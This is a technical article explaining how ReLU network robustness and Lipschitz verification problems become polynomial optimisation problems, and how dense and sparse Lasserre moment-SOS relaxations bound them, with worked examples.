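# Lasserre moment relaxations for verifying neural networks: dense and sparse variants and the limits of their scaling

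## How a trained network becomes a polynomial optimisation problem

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. The standard example is an image classifier, which computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Changes that no person would notice can make the classifier output the wrong class, and the aim of verification is to determine whether any change of a permitted size can do so for a particular image. For networks with the common activation function ReLU, this question can be written exactly as a polynomial optimisation problem (POP), which means finding the largest value of a polynomial over the points that satisfy a set of polynomial equations and inequalities.

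POPs are hard to solve, but the Lasserre hierarchy, which Jean-Bernard Lasserre proposed in 2001, bounds them systematically with a sequence of convex problems. Each is a semidefinite program (SDP), which optimises a linear objective over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Later programs give tighter bounds but are much larger. A bound is often enough for verification, because if an overestimate of the worst case is harmless, the worst case is too. Whether a program fits in a computer's memory depends on the number of variables in the POP, which of them occur together and the degree of its polynomials. The way the network is written as a POP determines all three.

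### What a verifier has to decide

The image is a vector $\bar{x}$ of pixel values. For a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, the allowed inputs are all vectors $x$ in which each pixel differs from its value in $\bar{x}$ by at most $\varepsilon$. These inputs form a box around $\bar{x}$. The classifier is robust at $\bar{x}$ if it outputs the true class for every input in the box.

An attack looks for a point of the box where the classifier fails. The best-known attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that most favours a wrong class and moves back into the box whenever it leaves. If PGD finds a misclassified input, the network is not robust on that box. If it finds none, the network may still fail somewhere in the box, because the search is local and often gets stuck far from the worst case (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026, *E-Globe*). Raghunathan, Steinhardt and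 Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, measured the gap between attack and certificate on a network with three hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PGD produced an error rate of 9% on 1,000 test images, while their semidefinite method left 18% without a certificate, so the true worst-case error lies between these two figures.

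Closing that gap exactly is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is also hard for deep networks only four neurons wide. The difficulty comes from the on/off pattern of the neurons. Fixing which ReLUs are active leaves a linear program, but the number of possible patterns doubles with every neuron.

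Given enough time, a *complete* verifier either proves the property or produces a counterexample for every instance. An *incomplete* verifier may leave an instance undecided. In practice, a complete verifier may do so too, because it can run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which an instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds through the network layer by layer and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. A moment relaxation without such splitting is an incomplete verifier because its bound, though valid, may be too loose to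 decide the instance.

### ReLU, its derivative and the box

The function $y = \max(0, x)$ is not a polynomial, but three polynomial conditions pin it down:

$$y(y - x) = 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

The equation has two solutions, $y = 0$ and $y = x$, and only the larger satisfies the inequalities. For $x = 2$, the solutions are 0 and 2, and $y \ge x$ excludes 0. For $x = -1$, they are 0 and $-1$, and $y \ge 0$ excludes $-1$. So for each $x$ the system has exactly one solution, the ReLU output $y = \max(0, x)$.

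Li and colleagues use a slightly different form of the same encoding to search for counterexamples. They write $x = p - q$ with $p, q \ge 0$ and $pq = 0$, so that $p$ is the ReLU output and $q$ is the $y - x$ of the conditions above. Any point that satisfies all the constraints is an actual run of the network, so a local solver that finds one with a bad enough output has found a counterexample. A relaxation instead enlarges the set of admissible points to give a bound that the worst case cannot exceed.

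"Exact" here means exact in real arithmetic. Computers run networks in floating point, but Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real numbers. A counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can therefore stop being one if the software executes the network differently.

Some neurons need no quadratic equation. If interval arithmetic shows that a ReLU's input stays negative over the whole box, its output is 0, and if the input stays positive, the output equals the input. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, call these ReLUs *determined* and the others *undecided*. Only the undecided ones make the network nonlinear over the box.

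The box has an encoding of degree two as well. A number $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$ exactly when

$$(x - l)(x - u) \le 0,$$

because the product of the two factors is positive as soon as $x$ leaves the interval on either side. The two linear inequalities $l \le x \le u$ describe the same set. The quadratic version is more useful in what follows because it puts a ceiling on $x^2$, and relaxations treat $x^2$ as an unknown in its own right.

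For Lipschitz constants one also needs the slope of ReLU, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, encode the slope $v$ at the point $x$ by

$$v(v - 1) = 0, \qquad (v - \tfrac{1}{2})\,x \ge 0.$$

The equation forces $v$ to be 0 or 1. At $x = 2$ the inequality becomes $2v - 1 \ge 0$, so $v = 1$. At $x = -1$ it becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} - v \ge 0$, so $v = 0$. At $x = 0$, where ReLU has no derivative, both values satisfy the conditions.

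### The margin problem

Take a network with $m$ hidden layers. Write $h_0 = x$ for the input and $h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_i h_{i-1} + b_i)$ for the activations of layer $i$, with weight matrix $A_i$ and bias vector $b_i$. The score of class $k$ is $c_k^\top h_m$. (A constant may be added to each score without changing anything below.) The margin problem looks for the input that most favours a particular wrong class over the true one:

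$$\begin{aligned}
\max\ \ & (c_{\text{wrong}} - c_{\text{true}})^\top h_m \\
\text{subject to}\ \ & h_i \ge 0,\quad h_i \ge A_i h_{i-1} + b_i,\quad h_i\,(h_i - A_i h_{i-1} - b_i) = 0 \quad (i = 1, \dots, m),\\
& (x - \bar{x} + \varepsilon)(x - \bar{x} - \varepsilon) \le 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Products and inequalities between vectors apply coordinate by coordinate. If the maximum is negative, no input in the box makes the network choose the wrong class. A full certificate needs a negative maximum for each wrong class, so certifying a digit classifier means solving nine of these problems per image.

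The objective is linear and every constraint has degree at most two, so this is a *quadratically constrained quadratic program* (QCQP). Raghunathan and colleagues introduced this formulation to relax it to an SDP. The input set can have any other shape that linear and quadratic constraints can describe, such as a Euclidean ball.

The hidden activations are treated as unknowns here, although the input determines all of them. This is called *lifting*, which means adding variables for intermediate values so that each polynomial stays simple. The three-hidden-layer digit network has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, so its margin problem has 1,134 variables, which is a lot for a POP solver.

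### The Lipschitz problem

The other route to a certificate bounds how fast the scores can change. A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$ for all $x$ and $x'$ in the set under study. To certify an image, let $f$ be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $f$ on the box, with distance measured by the largest change in any one pixel. No point of the box is further than $\varepsilon$ from $\bar{x}$, so $f$ can rise by at most $\varepsilon L$. If

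$$f(\bar{x}) + \varepsilon L < 0,$$

the wrong class cannot win anywhere in the box. An overestimate of $L$ is safe, though it certifies fewer images. An underestimate, such as one gets by sampling gradients at random points, proves nothing.

The product of the layers' own Lipschitz constants is an easy overestimate, and usually a poor one. A better bound starts from the fact that a smooth function can change no faster than its steepest gradient. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, turned this fact into a POP. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of weight matrices with the slopes of the neurons in between. Its size has to be measured in the *dual norm*, which for the per-pixel distance is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. That sum equals the largest value of $t^\top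 g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $t$ ranges over the vectors with entries between $-1$ and $1$. (The best $t$ simply copies the signs of $g$.) So one can maximise over $t$ and the input together. With $u_i$ for the vector of slopes in layer $i$ and $c = c_{\text{wrong}} - c_{\text{true}}$, the version that Chen and colleagues solve is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max\ \ & t^\top A_1^\top \mathrm{diag}(u_1)\, A_2^\top \mathrm{diag}(u_2) \cdots A_m^\top \mathrm{diag}(u_m)\, c \\
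\text{subject to}\ \ & u_i(u_i - 1) = 0,\quad (u_i - \tfrac{1}{2})(A_i h_{i-1} + b_i) \ge 0 \quad (i = 1, \dots, m),\\
& t^2 \le 1,
\end{aligned}$$

together with the box constraint on $x$ and the ReLU constraints for $h_1, \dots, h_{m-1}$. The last hidden layer $h_m$ drops out, because the gradient involves its slopes and not its values.

Latorre and colleagues let each slope range freely from 0 to 1, which discards information about which slopes can occur together at a single input. In exchange, their formulation covers smooth activation functions such as ELU and softplus, whose slopes have no exact polynomial description of this kind.

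The ReLU version needs extra care because the chain rule can fail for functions with kinks. Chen and colleagues give the example of mapping $x$ to the pair $(x, x)$ and then taking the maximum of the two entries. The result is $x$ itself, with slope 1. But if one sets the gradient of the maximum to zero wherever its two arguments are equal, which affects only a set of measure zero, the chain rule gives slope 0 everywhere. Chen and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks on a convex input set, the POP above still gives a valid Lipschitz constant.

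The Lipschitz bound from the POP can be larger than the true Lipschitz constant. For example, the two-neuron network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its slope in the encoding is $v_1 + v_2$, and at $x = 0$ the constraints allow $v_1 = v_2 = 1$, so the POP returns 2.

One advantage of the Lipschitz approach is that constants can be reused, because a constant that holds on a large region also holds on every smaller box inside it. Chen and colleagues computed constants on one region large enough for all the MNIST images, then checked 10,000 test images using only the inequality $f(\bar{x}) + \varepsilon L < 0$. The margin approach requires solving a new optimisation problem for every image.

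### What depth does to each problem

Each extra hidden layer adds a block of variables to the margin problem, with quadratic constraints that tie it to the previous block. The objective stays linear, so the problem's degree is at most two however deep the network is.

In the Lipschitz problem, each extra layer also adds a factor to the objective. Multiplying out the matrix product gives a sum over paths through the network, each running from one input through one neuron in each hidden layer to the output. The term for a path is a product of weights, one entry of $t$ and one slope variable per hidden layer, so the objective has degree $m + 1$. (Latorre and colleagues count weight matrices instead of hidden layers, so in their notation the degree equals the depth.) With one hidden layer, the objective is quadratic and the Lipschitz problem is a QCQP too. With two or more, it is not a QCQP unless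 one lifts the products of slopes into new variables, whose number grows quickly.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Raghunathan and colleagues compare relaxations on a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

with inputs in the box $-\varepsilon \le x_1, x_2 \le \varepsilon$ around the origin. To make a classifier of it, let the wrong class have score $z_1 + z_2$ and the true class the constant score 1. The margin problem is then

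$$\begin{aligned}
\max\ \ & z_1 + z_2 - 1 \\
\text{subject to}\ \ & z_1(z_1 - x_1 - x_2) = 0,\quad z_1 \ge 0,\quad z_1 \ge x_1 + x_2,\\
& z_2(z_2 - x_1 + x_2) = 0,\quad z_2 \ge 0,\quad z_2 \ge x_1 - x_2,\\
& x_1^2 \le \varepsilon^2,\quad x_2^2 \le \varepsilon^2.
\end{aligned}$$

This problem has four variables and only four on/off patterns, so we can check every pattern. If both neurons are active, the sum $z_1 + z_2$ is $2x_1$, which is at most $2\varepsilon$. If only one is active, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, again at most $2\varepsilon$. If neither is active, the sum is 0. The maximum of the objective is therefore $2\varepsilon - 1$, and the classifier is robust at the origin exactly when $\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}$.

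The Lipschitz problem for the same network has six variables:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max\ \ & v_1(t_1 + t_2) + v_2(t_1 - t_2) \\
\text{subject to}\ \ & v_1(v_1 - 1) = 0,\quad (v_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})(x_1 + x_2) \ge 0,\\
& v_2(v_2 - 1) = 0,\quad (v_2 - \tfrac{1}{2})(x_1 - x_2) \ge 0,\\
& t_1^2 \le 1,\quad t_2^2 \le 1,\quad x_1^2 \le \varepsilon^2,\quad x_2^2 \le \varepsilon^2.
\end{aligned}$$

With both slopes equal to 1 the objective is $2t_1$. With only one equal to 1 it is $t_1 + t_2$ or $t_1 - t_2$. In each case the best value is 2, so $L = 2$. At the origin $f = -1$, and the certificate $-1 + 2\varepsilon < 0$ again holds exactly when $\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}$. (The layer-by-layer product would give $L = 4$ and certify only $\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{4}$.)

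This agreement is a coincidence. If the box is centred at $(-1, 0)$ instead, $f$ is still $-1$ at the centre. As long as $\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}$, both neurons are off throughout the box, $f$ is constant and both methods certify the input. For $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 1, a neuron can switch on near a corner of the box, and the largest margin is $2\varepsilon - 2$, which is still negative. But one active neuron raises $L$ back to 2, so the Lipschitz bound $-1 + 2\varepsilon$ is no longer negative. Even with both problems solved exactly, the margin problem certifies every radius below 1, while the Lipschitz problem stops at $\tfrac{1}{2}$. This is because the Lipschitz certificate multiplies the steepest slope anywhere in the box by the full radius, although the score difference is constant over much of that distance.

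Now add a second hidden layer with a single neuron, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$, and let $y$ be the score of the wrong class. The margin problem gains one variable and three constraints,

$$y(y - z_1 + z_2) = 0, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z_1 - z_2,$$

its objective becomes $y - 1$, and it is still a QCQP. The Lipschitz problem gains a slope variable $w$ for the new neuron. It also gains $z_1$ and $z_2$ with their ReLU constraints, because the condition $(w - \tfrac{1}{2})(z_1 - z_2) \ge 0$ refers to them. Its objective is now

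$$w\,v_1(t_1 + t_2) - w\,v_2(t_1 - t_2),$$

a cubic. The smallest moment matrix, the basic object of Lasserre's method, has entries for products of at most two variables and so no place for a term like $w\,v_1 t_1$.

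## Dense and sparse moment relaxations

Lasserre's hierarchy replaces the points of a POP with probability measures, describes each measure by its moments, and keeps only finitely many moments. The first two steps leave the optimal value unchanged. The last step makes the problem computable and causes any gap between the bound and the true optimum.

The usual statement is for minimisation:

$$f^* = \min\ \{\, f(x) : g_i(x) \ge 0,\ i = 1, \dots, p \,\},$$

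where $f$ and the $g_i$ are polynomials in $n$ variables and $K$ is the set of points that satisfy the constraints. An equation counts as two inequalities. The margin and Lipschitz problems are maximisations, so they take this form after a change of sign, and a lower bound here becomes an upper bound there.

### From points to moments

Let $\mu$ be a probability measure on $K$. The average of $f$ under $\mu$ is at least $f^*$, and a measure with all its weight on a minimiser attains $f^*$. Minimising $f$ over points therefore gives the same value as minimising $\int f\,d\mu$ over measures. The new problem is linear in $\mu$, but $\mu$ ranges over an infinite-dimensional space.

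A polynomial's average depends on $\mu$ only through the moments $y_\alpha = \int x^\alpha\,d\mu$, the averages of the monomials $x^\alpha = x_1^{\alpha_1} \cdots x_n^{\alpha_n}$. In two variables, for example, $y_{21}$ is the average of $x_1^2 x_2$. If $f$ has coefficients $f_\alpha$, its average is

$$L_y(f) = \sum_\alpha f_\alpha\, y_\alpha,$$

which is linear in the moments. The hard part is to recognise which lists of numbers are the moments of a measure on $K$. Squares give a necessary condition: for any polynomial $p$, the average of $p^2$ cannot be negative, and neither can the average of $g_i\,p^2$, because $g_i \ge 0$ on $K$.

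Now keep only the moments of degree up to $2d$, so that $p$ has degree at most $d$. If $c$ is the vector of coefficients of $p$, then

$$L_y(p^2) = c^\top M_d(y)\, c.$$

Here $M_d(y)$ is the *moment matrix* of order $d$. It has a row and a column for every monomial of degree at most $d$, and the entry for $x^\alpha$ and $x^\beta$ is the moment of their product, $y_{\alpha+\beta}$. The expression is nonnegative for all $c$ exactly when the matrix is positive semidefinite, written $M_d(y) \succeq 0$. Each constraint gives a *localising matrix* $M_{d-\omega_i}(g_i y)$ in the same way, with entries $L_y(g_i\, x^\alpha x^\beta)$. The number $\omega_i$ is half the degree of $g_i$, rounded up, and it keeps the entries within degree $2d$. The moment relaxation of order $d$ is

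$$\rho_d = \min\ \{\, L_y(f) : L_y(1) = 1,\ M_d(y) \succeq 0,\ M_{d-\omega_i}(g_i y) \succeq 0,\ i = 1, \dots, p \,\}.$$

A moment relaxation is a semidefinite program (SDP) with the moments as unknowns. Its order must be at least half the degree of every polynomial in the problem, so a cubic objective requires order at least two.

### The unit disc

Take the problem of minimising $x_1 x_2$ subject to $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 \ge 0$. The minimum is $-\tfrac12$, at the point $(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2})$ and at its opposite. The order-one relaxation has six moments. With the rows of the moment matrix in the order $x_1, x_2, 1$, it is

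$$\min\ y_{11} \quad \text{subject to} \quad
\begin{pmatrix} y_{20} & y_{11} & y_{10} \\ y_{11} & y_{02} & y_{01} \\ y_{10} & y_{01} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad 1 - y_{20} - y_{02} \ge 0.$$

The localising matrix is a single number because the constraint already has degree two. To solve the relaxation by hand, choose $c = (1, 1, 0)$, which corresponds to $p = x_1 + x_2$. The matrix condition then gives $y_{20} + 2y_{11} + y_{02} \ge 0$, so

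$$y_{11} \ \ge\ -\tfrac12 (y_{20} + y_{02})\ \ge\ -\tfrac12.$$

The moments of either minimiser reach this value. Hence $\rho_1 = -\tfrac12$ and order one is already exact.

At order two the moment matrix has six rows, for $1, x_1, x_2, x_1^2, x_1x_2, x_2^2$, and there are 15 moments. The localising matrix, with rows for $x_1, x_2, 1$, grows to

$$\begin{pmatrix}
y_{20} - y_{40} - y_{22} & y_{11} - y_{31} - y_{13} & y_{10} - y_{30} - y_{12} \\
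y_{11} - y_{31} - y_{13} & y_{02} - y_{22} - y_{04} & y_{01} - y_{21} - y_{03} \\
y_{10} - y_{30} - y_{12} & y_{01} - y_{21} - y_{03} & 1 - y_{20} - y_{02}
\end{pmatrix}.$$

In this problem the extra conditions cannot improve the bound, but in general they are what separates one order from the next.

Optimal moments may not come from a single point. In the disc problem, putting weight $\tfrac12$ on each minimiser makes the first moments $y_{10}$ and $y_{01}$ both zero. Treating these moments as a solution gives the centre of the disc, where the objective is 0. Flat truncation, a rank condition used throughout *A Characterization for Tightness of the Sparse Moment-SOS Hierarchy* (Nie, Qu and colleagues, 2024), avoids this mistake. If the moment matrix has the same rank $r$ as a suitable smaller moment matrix inside it, the moments come from exactly $r$ points of $K$. In the relaxation above,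 all $r$ points are then minimisers and the bound is exact.

### Valid bounds and sum-of-squares certificates

Every order gives a valid bound. If $x$ is a point of $K$, the numbers $y_\alpha = x^\alpha$ satisfy all the conditions of the relaxation at every order, and $L_y(f) = f(x)$. The relaxation minimises over these lists of numbers and over others that belong to no measure at all, so its value can only be lower. Order $d+1$ keeps all the conditions of order $d$ and adds new ones, so

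$$\rho_d \le \rho_{d+1} \le \dots \le f^*.$$

A verifier can therefore stop at the first order whose bound settles the question.

The dual SDP looks for a proof of the bound:

$$\max\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad f - t = \sigma_0 + \sum_{i=1}^p \sigma_i\, g_i,$$

where each $\sigma$ is a sum of squares (SOS) of polynomials, $\sigma_0$ has degree at most $2d$ and $\sigma_i$ has degree at most $2(d - \omega_i)$. On $K$ every term on the right is nonnegative, so $f \ge t$ there. For the disc the certificate is

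$$x_1 x_2 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2)^2 + \tfrac12 (1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2),$$

which anyone can check by expanding it. The square $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ is the one that the hand calculation used. Applying $L_y$ to both sides of a certificate shows that $t \le L_y(f)$ for every feasible $y$, so the SOS value never exceeds the moment value. This matters in practice. A solver that stops early with feasible moments has only an overestimate of $\rho_d$, which proves nothing, while any feasible SOS identity proves its own $t$.

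### What convergence promises

Putinar's theorem of 1993 guarantees that such identities exist. If $f$ is strictly positive on $K$, and the constraints satisfy a compactness condition called *Archimedean*, then

$$f = \sigma_0 + \sum_{i=1}^p \sigma_i\, g_i$$

for some sums of squares $\sigma_0, \dots, \sigma_p$. The Archimedean condition asks for a polynomial $q$ of the same form, $\sigma_0 + \sum \sigma_i g_i$, such that the set where $q \ge 0$ is compact. This forces $K$ itself to be compact. The converse can fail, but adding the redundant constraint $R - \|x\|^2 \ge 0$ with a large enough $R$ always repairs it. For a neural network this is easy, because the inputs lie in a box and interval arithmetic then bounds every activation.

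For any $t < f^*$, the polynomial $f - t$ is positive on $K$, so by Putinar's theorem it has a certificate of some degree. Once $2d$ reaches that degree, $\rho_d \ge t$. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily close to $f^*$, $\rho_d$ converges to $f^*$.

The theorem does not indicate which order will be enough. Chen and colleagues point out that convergence is finite generically, meaning for almost all choices of the coefficients, but the order at which it happens may be far too large to compute. (Krivine's older certificate multiplies the constraints with each other instead of with squares. It leads to linear programs.)

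At a fixed order the bound may be well below the optimum even on a tiny problem. Minimise $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$ over variables that equal $1$ or $-1$, which the equations $x_i^2 = 1$ enforce. Two of the three variables must be equal, so the minimum is $-1$. Order one gives only $-\tfrac32$. Its matrix conditions allow the moment of every product $x_ix_j$ to be $-\tfrac12$, as if each pair disagreed three times out of four, which no three signs can do. At order two the bound is exact. With $f$ for the objective, $f + 1$ equals 4 when all the signs agree and 0 otherwise, so

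$$f + 1 = \tfrac14 (f + 1)^2$$

at every feasible point, and the right-hand side is the square of a quadratic. Squares of linear polynomials cannot prove this bound, and order one has no others.

### The cost of the dense form

All of the relaxations so far are *dense*: they place one moment matrix over all $n$ variables. Its side is the number of monomials of degree at most $d$, and the unknowns are the moments of degree at most $2d$:

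$$\text{side} = \binom{n+d}{d}, \qquad \text{number of moments} = \binom{n+2d}{2d}.$$

For a fixed order $d$, the side of the moment matrix grows like $n^d$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The digit network's margin problem has 1,134 variables, so its order-one moment matrix has side 1,135 and involves 644,680 moments. At order two, the side is 644,680 and the number of moments is about 70 billion. Chen and colleagues consider the second-order dense relaxation intractable for current solvers even when $n$ is not so large.

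### One moment matrix per clique

In many large problems, most pairs of variables never occur in the same monomial of the objective or in the same constraint. Waki and colleagues and Lasserre, in separate 2006 papers, showed how to use this pattern, called *correlative sparsity*. A graph represents it, with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that do occur together. The sparse relaxation places a separate moment matrix on each maximal clique, where a *clique* is a set of variables that are all joined to each other.

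The graph usually needs some extra edges first. Magron (2021), in *Sparse polynomial optimization*, gives an example with six variables:

$$f = x_2x_5 + x_3x_6 - x_2x_3 - x_5x_6 + x_1(-x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_4 + x_5 + x_6).$$

Its graph contains the cycle 2–5–6–3 with no shortcut across it. Adding an edge between 3 and 5 makes the graph *chordal*, meaning that every cycle of four or more nodes has a shortcut. The maximal cliques are then $\{1,4\}$, $\{1,2,3,5\}$ and $\{1,3,5,6\}$. At order two, the dense moment matrix has side 28, while the three clique matrices have sides 6, 15 and 15, and the number of moments falls from 210 to 115. There is usually more than one way to make a graph chordal, and the choice affects the clique sizes. Adding every possible edge always makes the graph chordal, but it gives the dense relaxation again.

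The maximal cliques of a chordal graph have the *running intersection property*. They can be put in an order $I_1, \dots, I_l$ such that each new clique overlaps with all the earlier ones together only inside a single earlier clique:

$$I_{k+1} \cap (I_1 \cup \dots \cup I_k) \subseteq I_s \quad \text{for some } s \le k.$$

Two cliques always have this property. The cliques of a chain such as $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + \dots + x_{99}x_{100}$, which are the 99 pairs of neighbouring variables, also have it.

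If the objective is a sum of polynomials that each use the variables of one clique, and each constraint $g_i$ uses only the variables of some clique $I_{k(i)}$, the sparse relaxation of order $d$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_d = \min\ \{\, L_y(f) :\ & L_y(1) = 1,\ M_d(y, I_k) \succeq 0,\ k = 1, \dots, l, \\
& M_{d-\omega_i}(g_i y, I_{k(i)}) \succeq 0,\ i = 1, \dots, p \,\}.
\end{aligned}$$

$M_d(y, I_k)$ is the submatrix of the full moment matrix whose rows and columns use only variables from $I_k$. The matrices of two cliques are linked only by the moments of their shared variables, which appear in both. In the dual, each sum of squares uses only the variables of one clique.

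With the running intersection property and a redundant ball constraint for each clique, $\theta_d$ also converges to $f^*$, because measures on the cliques can be combined into one measure on all the variables. For example, if the cliques are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, and the measures for $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(x_2,x_3)$ agree on the distribution of $x_2$, we can draw $x_2$ from that distribution and then draw $x_1$ and $x_3$ independently, each from its own measure given $x_2$. This gives a measure on all three variables that matches both of the original ones. Running intersection allows the same construction clique by clique, since each new clique has to agree with only one earlier clique. Magron sketches a proof on the dual side. A lemma of Grimm and colleagues (2007) splits a positive $f$ into polynomials that are each positive on the feasible set of one clique, and Putinar's theorem then applies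 to each of them.

### Two discs that share a variable

A problem with three variables shows the sparse form in full:

$$\min\ x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1,\quad x_2^2 + x_3^2 \le 1.$$

The variables $x_1$ and $x_3$ never meet, so the cliques are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. At order one, with the constant again in the last row, the dense relaxation has the matrix

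$$\begin{pmatrix}
y_{200} & y_{110} & y_{101} & y_{100} \\
y_{110} & y_{020} & y_{011} & y_{010} \\
y_{101} & y_{011} & y_{002} & y_{001} \\
y_{100} & y_{010} & y_{001} & 1
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sparse relaxation replaces it by two matrices with three rows each:

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_{200} & y_{110} & y_{100} \\ y_{110} & y_{020} & y_{010} \\ y_{100} & y_{010} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad
\begin{pmatrix} y_{020} & y_{011} & y_{010} \\ y_{011} & y_{002} & y_{001} \\ y_{010} & y_{001} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

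They share the moments $y_{010}$ and $y_{020}$, and $y_{101}$, the moment of $x_1x_3$, has disappeared. Each block is a copy of the disc problem, so $y_{110} \ge -\tfrac12$ and $y_{011} \ge -\tfrac12$, and the bound is $-1$. The point $(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2})$ attains it. The certificate is the sum of two disc certificates:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + 1 ={}& \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 + \tfrac12(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2) \\
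&+ \tfrac12(x_2+x_3)^2 + \tfrac12(1 - x_2^2 - x_3^2).
\end{aligned}$$

The saving is slight on a problem this small, but at order two the sparse relaxation already replaces the dense relaxation's 10 × 10 moment matrix with two 6 × 6 matrices.

### What the sparse form can lose

Any moments that satisfy the dense relaxation also satisfy the sparse one, so $\theta_d \le \rho_d \le f^*$. The sparse bound is valid but may be weaker.

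At order one, the sparse relaxation of a QCQP with chordal cliques gives the same bound as the dense relaxation. The multipliers $\sigma_i$ are nonnegative numbers at this order, so $\sigma_0 = f - t - \sum \sigma_i g_i$ contains only products of variables that are joined in the graph, and its coefficient matrix is zero everywhere else. A positive semidefinite matrix with a chordal pattern of nonzero entries is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one per clique, by a theorem that Magron traces to papers from the 1980s. Any dense certificate of order one therefore splits into a sparse one with the same bound.

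From order two on this argument fails, because the squares can contain monomials that cancel when they are added up. Nie and colleagues give an example with the same cliques, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, on the box where every variable lies between $-1$ and $1$:

$$f = \underbrace{x_1^2 + (x_1x_2 - 1)^2}_{f_1} + \underbrace{(x_2x_3)^2 + (x_3 - 1)^2}_{f_2}.$$

The minimum is 1, and the dense relaxation proves it at order two with

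$$f - 1 = (x_1x_2 + x_3 - 1)^2 + (x_1 - x_2x_3)^2.$$

Each square produces a term in $x_1x_2x_3$, and the two terms cancel. A sparse certificate cannot contain that monomial, since each of its squares uses only $x_1, x_2$ or only $x_2, x_3$. It has to split the bound between the two cliques with a polynomial $q$ in the shared variable alone, so that $f_1 \ge q(x_2)$ and $f_2 \ge 1 - q(x_2)$. For fixed $x_2$, the minimum of $f_1$ is $1/(1+x_2^2)$ and that of $f_2$ is $x_2^2/(1+x_2^2)$. These minima add up to 1, so $q(x_2)$ would have to equal $1/(1+x_2^2)$, which is not a polynomial. The sparse relaxation is therefore not exact at any finite order.

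Two cliques always satisfy the running intersection property, so the sparse bounds converge to 1, and in this example they can converge quickly. At order two, $q$ has degree at most four. The best such polynomial approximation to $1/(1+x_2^2)$ errs by up to about 0.007 in each direction, which keeps the sparse bound below 0.986. At order three, the corresponding limit is 0.998. For verification, a loss of this size matters only if the true margin is close to zero.

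Without running intersection, a sparse relaxation may never reach the true minimum, however high its order. Nie and colleagues construct a problem on the pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, with objective $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $(3,3,3)$ as its only feasible point. The true minimum is 9, but the sparse bound is $\tfrac92$ at every order from two upwards. Taken separately, the pair constraints also allow $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(x_1,x_3)$ to be $(1,1)$ or $(2,2)$, and $(x_2,x_3)$ to be $(1,2)$ or $(2,1)$. If each pair takes these two values with probability one half, every variable is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so all the shared moments agree and the average objective is $\tfrac92$. But no single point has $x_1 = x_2$, $x_1 = x_3$ and $x_2 \ne x_3$. These moments also pass the rank test on each pair, so flat truncation on each clique does not prove that a sparse relaxation is exact. The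 graph construction would have avoided the problem, because three pairwise connected variables form a single clique.

Nie and colleagues prove that the sparse relaxation is exact at some finite order if running intersection holds, the problem is feasible, and the equations on each clique have only finitely many solutions, as they do when variables are restricted to $1$ and $-1$. The margin problem fails the last condition because a network's inputs are continuous, though its relaxation may still be exact for other reasons.

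### Which monomials occur

Correlative sparsity depends on which variables meet. *Term sparsity* depends on which monomials actually occur. Magron's example is

$$f = x_1^{99}x_2 + x_1x_2^{100}.$$

The polynomial has only two variables, and they occur together, so they form a single clique and correlative sparsity does not make the relaxation smaller. Although the polynomial has just two terms, the lowest possible relaxation order is 51, which gives a moment matrix of side 1,378.

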